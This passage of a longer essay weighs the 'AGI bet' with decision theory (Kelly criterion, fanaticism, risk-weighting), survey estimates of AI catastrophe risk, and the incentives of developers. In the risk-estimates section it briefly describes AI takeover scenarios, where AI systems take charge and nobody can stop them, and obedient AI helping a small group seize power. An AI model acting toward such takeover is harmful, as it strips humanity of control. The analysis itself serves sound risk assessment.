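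*flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends taking such bets and attributes the sense of paradox to our intuitions. It argues that there is nothing wrong with accepting if a win would make the world more than twice as good, with every reason for doubt already included. This is a fair warning against changing the terms of the example, but it assumes that expected value should decide, which many people who refuse the bet dispute.

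### The Kelly criterion

Gamblers have a well-known rule against staking everything. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, applies to someone who can make the same favourable bet many times. If they stake a fraction f of their wealth at even money, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. With a probability p of winning, their wealth grows in the long run at a rate of

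p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

per bet, which is highest when f = 2p − 1.

*The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a player who starts with $100 and bets 300 times on heads, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking $1 each time wins $60 on average. Staking 20% of current wealth, as Kelly recommends, typically turns the $100 into about $42,000. Staking everything each time almost certainly ends in ruin within a few tosses.

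With Bankman-Fried's 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is only 2% of the bankroll. A bigger prize raises the recommended stake, but never to 100%. If a win has probability p and pays b times the stake, the best fraction to bet is p − (1 − p)/b, which stays below p however large b is.

In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied this to technology. He agreed that inventions such as petrol, refrigerants and medicines are great bets, even though some fail and do harm. But he argued that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, which a sensible gambler never does, even on a great bet.

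Several of his readers objected that Kelly's rule assumes each doubling of money is worth the same amount. Abram Demski makes the same argument in detail in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. The average result of a series of independent bets is the product of the average results of each bet, so someone who wants the highest average wealth should stake everything every time, no matter how often they play.

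Constantin disagrees. She points out that the logarithm comes from multiplying wealth repeatedly, so Kelly's rule needs no assumption about how people value money. In the long run, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who stakes any other fraction. Those who stake more rely on winning streaks whose probability shrinks towards zero.

Both are right about the mathematics. Over any finite number of bets, the all-in bettor has some chance of winning every one, and the prize for doing so is large enough to give that strategy the highest average result. Kelly's rule gives the best typical result. They disagree about whether the average or the typical result matters, and Demski doubts that typical results are a good guide. Someone who looks only at the median outcome ignores whatever happens in the worst 49% of cases. In the AGI bet, they would accept any launch risk below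 50%, even if success were barely better than stagnation.

Demski also considers ergodicity economics, developed mainly by Ole Peters. Peters argues that averaging over possibilities makes sense for an insurer with many customers, but that an individual, who has only one life, should average over time. Time averaging seems to suit humanity, which also has only one history, but it needs a long series of bets, and a failed launch would end the series. Demski objects that Peters has to choose which quantity to average, and that choosing the growth rate of wealth is much like assuming logarithmic utility from the start.

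### Which objections succeed

The objection about repeated play holds against using Kelly's formula for a single launch. Without repetition, the formula depends on valuing the whole world logarithmically. Extinction is then infinitely bad, as having no years left was in Bostrom's formula when γ was 1 or more, so the break-even risk is zero.

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026) makes a similar complaint about money. Logarithmic utility treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad, which is an exaggeration for a doctor just out of medical school. Extinction is more final, but a rule that treats it as infinitely bad cannot choose between betting on AGI and stagnating if a stagnant world carries any background risk of extinction, because both options then score minus infinity.

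Another reader argued that AI research is many bets rather than one. The chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion were separate projects, and developers can do more research after each success and less after each failure. This is a good reply for systems whose failures people can survive, but not for a system that could kill everyone, because nobody can stake only a small part of humanity's survival.

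Splitting AGI development into many releases may increase the danger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns that a company might apply the same risk limit to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2% risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

A third reader said that refusing a technology is the real 100% bet, because it means acting as if the critics were certainly right. This is partly true of a permanent ban, but not of a refusal that society can reverse.

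Alexander's argument therefore sets no limit on launch risk, but it gives a reason, independent of Kelly's formula, to treat survivable experiments differently from those humanity could not survive.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest risk of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His examples of what an AI might explain include quantum gravity, consciousness and why anything exists. He said his own parameter might be as high as 0.02, or 2%, but he didn't use a formula to set it.

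Many readers took this for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had not given one. He then gave an estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

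The two numbers match by coincidence. The Faust parameter is a limit on acceptable risk, and evidence about AI should change that limit only if it also changes the value of the prize. The other number is a forecast. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he reached it by taking the geometric mean of the roughly 50% his rationalist friends would consider sane and the roughly 0.1% all his other friends would, which gives 2.2%. One reader of the first post accepted his limit but thought the risk could not reasonably be below 30%, in which case the same limit is a reason to stop.

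A limit of 2% could come from either of the two steps. If Aaronson goes by expected value, the break-even formula implies that he thinks a world with all the answers is only about 2% better than one without them. If he thinks it would be much better than that, he must be giving extra weight to the risk of losing everything. In an earlier post, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, Aaronson called the choice between these attitudes to risk an ethical one. He wrote that people should still be able to endorse their choice in whichever possible universe they end up, but a failed AGI launch would leave nobody to endorse or regret it.

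AGI's supporters also hope for more than answers to great questions. Someone who would accept a 2% risk for knowledge alone might accept more for knowledge and an end to ageing. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest acceptable risk of extinction from AI. He does not give his own number but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

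If expected value decides, a large enough prize can justify almost any risk. The best-known example is the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles each time its probability halves. The expected value is therefore infinite, although the player has a three-quarters chance of winning $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* says it seems absurd that a rational person should pay millions or even billions to play.

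If the player values winnings logarithmically, the game is worth only $4. But Karl Menger pointed out, as *St. Petersburg paradox* explains, that if the prizes grow fast enough, the paradox returns for any way of valuing outcomes that has no upper limit.

The AGI bet has the same structure. As W grows, the break-even risk, 1 − S/W, approaches 100%. If success is worth a billion times as much as stagnation, expected value favours a launch with a success rate of two in a billion. If success is infinitely valuable, a launch with a 99% risk and a launch with a 1% risk both have infinite expected value, so comparing the two values cannot show that the safer launch is better. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he knew of nobody who had thought about infinite values and felt good about their conclusions.

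Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of a vast gain to a certain but modest one. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* compares saving one life for certain with funding speculative research that has a tiny chance of creating arbitrarily many happy lives, and the research has the higher expected value.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts this result because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone can have a good outcome for certain, or a 99% chance of one a thousand times better. Most people would take the 99% chance. Suppose they are then offered more trades, each of which multiplies the prize by a thousand and lowers the chance of winning by a hundredth of its current value. After 2,000 trades, the chance of winning is about two in a billion. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to refuse one of the trades, even though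 it seems as reasonable as the others.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) identifies other problems with rejecting fanaticism. Someone who rejects it may have to let very small differences in probability change their choices completely, or let a decision today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. The second problem can arise if the total value of history has an upper limit. The value another happy century adds then depends on how close history already is to that limit, and therefore on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

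His defence favours the AGI bet less clearly than it might seem, because tiny chances of vast losses also count. If W = 10 and S = 1, the break-even risk is 90%. But if one failed launch in a million led to lasting misery worth −1 billion and the rest ended in extinction, the average failure would be worth −1,000 and the break-even risk would fall to 0.9%. Someone who accepts fanaticism has to compare very speculative estimates of extreme gains and losses, and can defend almost any limit on risk by adjusting those estimates.

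### Ceilings and cut-offs

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article considers a limit of $17 million for the St Petersburg game, which makes the game worth a little over $25. The article objects that an extra dollar always seems to be worth something. But value can keep rising towards a limit without reaching it, as well-being does in the economists' models when risk aversion is high.

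If success can be at most B times as good as stagnation, the break-even risk is at most 1 − 1/B, which is 50% when B is 2 and 99% when B is 100. Such a ceiling rules out betting on a two-in-a-billion chance of success, but it leads to caution only if stagnation is fairly close to the best possible world. People have good reason to believe it is that close if they think a stagnant planet could be free, healthy and happy, but not if they expect tyranny.

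The other way is to ignore very small probabilities. Bernoulli suggested this, and Constantin thinks that treating chances below some limit as impossible would let people maximise expected value without the absurd results. With a cut-off of one in a million, the chance of lasting misery in the example above no longer counts, and the break-even risk returns to 90%.

One problem with a cut-off is that it ignores a risk just below it but counts one just above it in full. It would also ignore each of a million independent risks of one in two million, which together give a 39% chance of disaster. A cut-off hardly affects the main dispute about AGI, since a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of success are both too large to ignore.

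### Giving more weight to the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak changes the second step instead. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about the spread of a gamble's possible outcomes as well as their average. Her risk-weighted theory starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person weights a 50% chance of improvement at less than 50%.

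If the weight is the square of the probability, a 50% chance counts as 25% and a 90% chance as 81%. With catastrophe worth nothing, launching AGI is better than stagnation when (1 − p)² × W > S, which gives

p < 1 − √(S/W).

At W = 2 the break-even risk falls from 50% to 29%. Someone with this attitude can agree that two Earths are exactly twice as good as one and still refuse Bankman-Fried's game, because they would need at least a 71% chance of winning.

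This is also the limit for someone who goes by expected value but thinks value grows with the square root of the number of Earths. For a simple choice between a sure thing and a gamble with extinction, squaring the chance of success and taking the square root of the prize always give the same answer. So we can't tell from a person's refusal of the AGI bet which of the two steps they disagree with.

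The table sets the value of stagnation at 1 and shows the highest launch risk that each rule allows. In the row with a ceiling, an outcome's value is 2x/(x + 1), where x is its value before the ceiling applies.

| Rule for choosing | W = 2 | W = 10 | W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Risk-weighted, chance of success squared | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| Risk-weighted, chance of success cubed | 21% | 54% | 78% |
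| Expected value, with a ceiling at twice stagnation | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| Best median outcome | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithm of the world's total value | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Risk-weighting lowers the break-even risk considerably when success is about twice as good as stagnation, but much less when success is worth vastly more. On the longtermist figures for stagnation, where success is worth 500 million times as much, squaring the chance of success lowers the break-even risk only from 99.9999998% to 99.996%. Someone who rejects such a gamble has to adopt a ceiling or a cut-off, or dispute the 500 million figure.

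Critics of Buchak's theory object that it can lead people to make a plan and then abandon it halfway, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Expected value avoids this. Her theory also leaves open how much weight the worst case should get, and the table shows that answers that seem reasonable can differ by more than ten percentage points. But expected value is also a choice of weights, and it is not obviously the right default when the worst case is the end of humanity.

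### The same doubts about caution

Doubts about vast numbers also weaken some arguments against the bet. Häggström considers an AI model with a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. If he also counts 10^16 possible future people, Bostrom's estimate, the figure rises to 10 billion. On Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling space, even a risk of 10^−30 can amount to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks the chance that crossing a street somehow sets off a global catastrophe is greater than that, so anyone who took such calculations literally could hardly leave the house.

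According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to their view. A ceiling or a cut-off would greatly weaken the claim that a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving millions of lives today. For example, if the whole future could never count for more than 800 billion lives, Häggström's one-in-a-million risk would mean an expected loss of about 800,000 future lives instead of 10 billion.

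However, a ceiling does not weaken every argument for caution. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* compares extinction with delay, and a ceiling can make delay look even better. If a future of 500 million years would already be almost as good as possible, giving up the other 500 million loses very little value, while extinction still loses nearly all of it. Risk-weighting also favours caution because it gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

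The case against a launch at a 10% risk can rest solely on the 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Neither the probability nor the current population is speculative in the way that 10^16 future people are. Häggström has come to see arguments about the distant future as an impractical detour, when the people at risk include everyone his readers know.

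## How likely catastrophe is with AGI and without it

Any rule for deciding the bet needs both the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe and the chance of disaster if nobody builds it. Most public estimates cover only AGI. In 2023 Scott Alexander estimated both, putting the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20% and the chance that a world without AI ends up dead or in deep decline within a century at 50% or more. Without AI, he thought, people would most likely kill themselves with engineered germs. If they didn't, he expected stagnation, falling birth rates and worsening government to cause the decline.

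Alexander added that he did not have to support speeding up AI just because 20% is less than 50%. Short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of collapse. If his 50% risk were spread evenly over the century, a five-year pause would carry a 3.4% risk of collapse, so the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk from 20% to below about 17%. He expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, which would make an early pause even less risky.

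### Splitting the 50%

The 30-point difference between the 50% risk without AGI and the 20% risk with it may overstate AGI's benefit, because the 50% includes decline, from which people might recover. AGI would lower the risk only to the extent that it removes existing dangers, and it may create others, such as new weapons.

Suppose the 50% consists of a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of decline. Give a century that goes well a value of 1, with or without AGI, so that safety is the only reason to build it. If decline is half as bad as extinction, the expected loss without AGI is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30, and not building is worth 0.70. Now suppose a successful launch halves that loss to 0.15 but adds new dangers that cost 0.05. The world after a successful launch is then worth 0.80, and launching is better only if

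(1 − p) × 0.80 > 0.70

which means a launch risk below 12.5%. Other assumptions give these break-even risks:

| How bad decline is, compared with extinction | AGI removes all the other dangers | AGI removes half of them | AGI removes half and adds new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| Half as bad | 30% | 18% | 12.5% |
| A tenth as bad | 14% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The 20% and the 50% are Alexander's figures, and the other inputs are illustrative. His 20% is low enough to favor the bet on AGI in four of the nine cases. He might assign more of the 50% to extinction, since he considers synthetic biology the most likely danger. If extinction gets 30 points and decline gets 20, the middle row becomes 40%, 25% and 20%.

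If a successful launch also made life twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise from 12.5% to 56%. Most of the tolerance for risk would then come from the hoped-for benefits of AGI rather than the dangers it would remove.

### Recent estimates of the danger from AI

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Speaking as a private citizen in a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks the risk is significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto a week earlier by calling the risk over the next three years "high". According to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026), he puts the three-year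 risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems being in charge and nobody, not even an American president, being able to stop them. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. A 10% risk of takeover would then mean a 5% risk of death for the average person and a 2.5% risk of extinction.

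The bet depends on the risk if AGI is launched, which is higher than the risk by a given date because AGI might not exist by then. Christiano sees perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down, and he thinks the takeover risk on that path is higher than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, even a 10% risk on that path implies a risk of about 30% if superintelligence is launched.

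In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him admitting that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, while Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something much milder than extinction.

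Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. That is a reason to discount a company's publicity, but it doesn't explain Hubinger's statement well, because he said his own employer was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Employees also see new models before the public does, but this inside knowledge does not make a figure such as 10% precise, because nobody has a record of forecasting events like these.

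Panels of forecasters give lower numbers. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
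| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% estimate is probably the closest any panel has come to estimating launch risk, because it is conditional on something like AGI arriving. But it excludes a takeover that kills few people and includes disasters that most people would survive. Some of the forecasters expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules before a disaster that deadly could happen.

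Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. A month earlier, 59 leading figures in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. The organisers had invited people who already took these dangers seriously.

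### Why older surveys disagree so much

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents estimated in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The models probably repeat what people have written, including the results of such surveys, so their agreement with the researchers adds little evidence.

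Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of about 5% and one of 10%. That is good evidence that small changes in wording matter little, but larger ones might matter more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates fell about a millionfold. A staff member there expected a weaker effect on experts, most of whom already had considered views, but nobody had tested this.

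*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or people who were already worried may have sought them out.

Discussion has done little to settle the matter. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast disasters, debated them in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Few participants changed their minds, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

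Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also gives estimates that assume AGI exists by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their figure from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

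Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The tournament's organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100, so they rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' forecasts. The people who did this well gave lower estimates of risk, which may reflect good judgement or only an understanding of their fellow forecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' record covers short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics, and the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released.

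The estimates differ enough to change whether the bet is worth taking. In Jones's launch model with γ = 2, a risk of up to 4.9% is acceptable if growth would continue without AGI, and up to 12% if it would stop. The superforecasters' 1% is below both limits. A launch risk of 30%, as Christiano's figures suggest, is far above both, and would be acceptable only if AGI also halved the death rate and growth would stop without it.

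### Dangers that do not come from AI

The most widely cited estimates of existential risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. *Extinction of the human species* describes the estimates as Ord's own judgements of how likely the various dangers are relative to one another. He did not calculate them from a record of past disasters. His total includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, while the tournament counted only extinction or a fall in population to below 5,000 people.

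| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |

The superforecasters estimated the total separately, so their figures for individual causes do not add up to 1%. The median expert gave 6% for extinction from all causes. On nuclear war, the superforecasters nearly agree with Ord, but on engineered pathogens his figure is more than 300 times theirs. His broader definition can explain some of that gap, since a plague that left scattered survivors might still ruin humanity's future.

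All of them consider AI the largest single risk of extinction. For disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, however, the superforecasters rank nuclear war above AI, at 4% by 2100 compared with about 2%. The case for AGI as a protection therefore looks stronger if the aim is to prevent mass death rather than extinction.

Subtracting AI risk from each total leaves a background risk of roughly 0.07% a year on Ord's figures, 0.04% on the experts' and 0.008% on the superforecasters'. Many worked examples use 0.2% a year, which is much higher but can still be reasonable for someone who, like Alexander, also counts deep decline as a disaster.

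### AGI as the way out

Arturo Macías argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that humanity needs AGI to escape the nuclear age. Financial crises, climate change and political disputes would not end civilisation by themselves, but they make war more likely, and a war can turn nuclear. If the yearly risk never falls, a nuclear war will eventually happen. Macías once hoped that trade, education and more open government would gradually make the world safe. The return to one-man rule in Russia and China persuaded him that such progress can be lost within ten years.

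He hopes that a superhuman AI could find political solutions that people can't, and that governments would trust it because it would belong to no human faction. He concludes that humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

Macías also argues from the fact that nobody has detected alien civilisations. Nuclear war could explain this, but an AI that killed its makers would survive and could spread through space, where others might notice it. He thinks this suggests that nuclear war is the greater danger. The inference is weak, because intelligent life may be rare and an AI that destroys its makers would not necessarily expand.

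One reader replied that he would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for a decade of safety research. How good a trade that is depends on the chance of extinction from other causes during the wait:

| Background risk based on | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.7% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Tournament experts | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.08% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

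If only survival counts and waiting would remove AGI's risk, launching now is justified only if it is less dangerous than the whole wait. With a launch risk of 10% and Ord's estimate of background risk, a 50-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the launch risk by a little over three percentage points, and a ten-year wait if it cuts it by about 0.6 points. Even if AGI ended every other danger at launch, these estimates would not justify a 10% risk to avoid a delay of a few decades.

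Macías could answer that he fears the collapse of civilisation and billions of deaths, which are much more likely than extinction. If the superforecasters' 4% is right and such a war would kill half of humanity, the average person has a 2% risk of dying in one by 2100. Preventing that would be an enormous achievement, but an AGI launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone would kill five times as many people on average.

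AGI might not prevent catastrophes from other causes. The experts in the 2026 survey attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. Combined with their other answers, this implies a roughly 5% probability of catastrophe from other causes in both cases. They apparently expect rapid progress to add about eight percentage points of risk from AI and remove almost none of the other risk. This is only a rough indication, because the medians cannot be combined exactly and AI could still become powerful later in the slow case.

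Macías suggests that missile shields, made affordable by cheap rockets, could reduce the nuclear danger even without AGI. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, warns that a country with an effective shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, and that its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. The paper predicts that a burst of new technology would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but could also bring better protection, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs.

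### Between extinction and flourishing

Forethought's larger objection is to what it calls the "all or nothing" view of AGI, in which either developers fail to align AI and humanity permanently loses control, or they succeed and AI solves every other problem. The simplest version of the bet has the same two outcomes, but a perfectly obedient AI could help a few people seize power.

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Machines that did these jobs could be built never to refuse. A company that controlled the most advanced AI might even create its own army. The result could be a rich and technically advanced world in which most people had no say. It could last a very long time, because there would be no discontented officials to overthrow the rulers.

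To include this in the formula, let x be the probability that a small group uses AGI to take lasting power, and T the value of the world it would rule. The break-even risk becomes

p < 1 − S/W − x(1 − T/W).

With stagnation worth 1 and an illustrative 20% chance of such a seizure, the limits are:

| Value of the world under a small group (T) | Break-even risk if W = 2 | Break-even risk if W = 10 |
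|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as stagnation | 40% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 70% |
| −1, worse than extinction | 20% | 68% |
| −10 | Never worth launching | 50% |

Without this third outcome, the limits would be 50% and 90%. When success is worth ten times as much as stagnation, most of the reduction in the limit comes from losing a fifth of the chance of success, and how bad the rulers are hardly matters unless they are monstrous. But how bad they are can determine whether the bet is worth taking if success is worth only twice as much as stagnation.

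Stagnation could end in tyranny too, as Thiel fears, and that would lower S. But the 2026 survey gives some reason to worry more about rapid AI progress. Its experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. They also estimated a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian if AI progress were rapid.

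Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. People would then have to make decisions far faster than their institutions allow. If the last century had passed ten times as quickly, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

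An aligned superintelligence might give good advice in such a crisis, but groups can agree to share power only while several of them still have power to bargain with. Forethought therefore recommends acting before AGI arrives, for instance by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many people access to the best models. These measures would make a successful launch more valuable whenever it happened, and a pause would help only if governments used the time to carry them out.

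## Who decides and who bears the risk

The break-even formulas treat humanity as a single gambler, but a few companies and governments will decide whether to launch AGI, and everyone's lives will depend on the result. The people who decide may accept much more risk than is good for everyone else, even if they calculate correctly and wish nobody harm.

### A private gamble with everyone's lives

Suppose that life without AGI is worth 1 to an ordinary person, and life after a successful launch is worth 1.25. If the launch fails, everyone dies, so an ordinary person's break-even risk of failure is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. The head of the company that launches the AGI gets the same cures and cheaper goods, plus a fortune, fame and influence over what comes next. Suppose this makes success worth 2 to the executive, who still loses only 1 if the launch fails. The executive's break-even risk is then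 1 − 1/2, or 50%.

More generally, let G be society's gain from success and L its loss from catastrophe, and let k be the developer's share of the gains divided by its share of the losses. The developer's break-even risk is then

p = kG/(kG + L)

which equals society's when k = 1. In the example k is 4. The same fourfold advantage would turn the 4.9% limit from Jones's launch model into 17%.

Nobody knows how large k is. Inventors usually capture only a small part of the value of their inventions, but an executive would also bear only a tiny part of the loss in an extinction, one life among eight billion. Another billion dollars may add little to the well-being of someone already rich, which would keep k low, but glory and power may not lose their appeal so quickly. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, and Haggstrom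 suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei more than money does.

Fear of a rival raises the limit again. Suppose a rival may launch a system with a 50% risk of catastrophe. If the rival succeeds, an executive who held back gets only what everyone else gets, 1.25. If r is the chance that the rival launches, holding back is worth (1 − r) × 1 + r × 0.5 × 1.25, which gives these break-even risks:

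| Chance that the rival launches (r) | Society's break-even risk | The executive's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% | 59% |
| 100% | 50% | 69% |

If the rival is certain to launch a system with a 50% risk, society should prefer any system with a lower risk. The executive would accept a risk of up to 69%, and so might launch a system more dangerous than the rival's just to win.

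Suppose two such companies each have a system with a 60% risk. Either would hold back if it were sure the other would too. But if the other is going to launch, holding back is worth 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, while launching first is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. So both hurry to launch, and with an even chance of being first, each executive can expect 0.65, instead of the 1 they would get if both waited.

Self-interest can raise the limit on acceptable risk even without a profit motive. In Binder's model, a government that fears its own destruction should accept several times as much risk as humanity as a whole should.

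### Old and young, rich and poor

The interests of ordinary people conflict too. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. His timing formula shows how much age matters. The table counts only years of life, with a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 20% a year:

| Average years left without AGI | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
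|---|---|---|
| 5 | About a week | 50% |
| 10 | 2 years | 33% |
| 40 | 7.7 years | 11% |
| 60 | 9.6 years | 7% |

Poor people have a higher break-even risk because they have less to lose. In the build-or-never model, with a 3% discount rate and life after AGI twice as good as the average life now, the break-even risk is 72% for the average person, 86% for someone whose present life is half as good as the average, and 58% for someone whose present life is one and a half times as good.

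These figures assume that the poor would share fully in the benefits. Bostrom recognises that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but sets this aside in his paper. Unequal access could change the answer considerably. If AGI lengthens life without improving it, the average person's break-even risk at a 3% discount rate is 44%, but only 28% for someone with an even chance of getting the treatments.

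Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because badly off people have less to lose and more to gain, and because the old and sick may die before a launch becomes safer. Suppose half the population has 10 years left on average and the other half 60. With a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life, the break-even risk for the whole population is 55%. It rises to 62% if the interests of the group with 10 years left count double.

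Bostrom argues that people in the poorest countries have fewer years left, on average, in which to wait for AGI than people in the richest, even though poor countries have younger populations. This gap is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

The old have already had more life than the young, so it is less clear that they are worse off. Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans than the years they have lived so far. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. Measured by total lifespan, the worst-off people in rich countries are those now aged about 80, because children can expect to benefit from decades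 of medical progress.

The main exception is the view that about seventy years is a full life and that further years add little, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. He accepts that it would make the best wait before launch significantly longer. Success would be worth less, since much of its value lies in the extra centuries of life. The young would get priority because they could lose the years they need for a full life, while the old would have little to lose from either a launch or a delay.

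He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and poor prospects that now come with age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People choosing on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not settle who should have priority. Bostrom mostly ranks people by how they would fare without AGI. But if a launch fails, the five-year-olds it kills will have had far shorter lives than any pensioner who would have died during a delay. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off might therefore want a longer wait than average.

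### Consent

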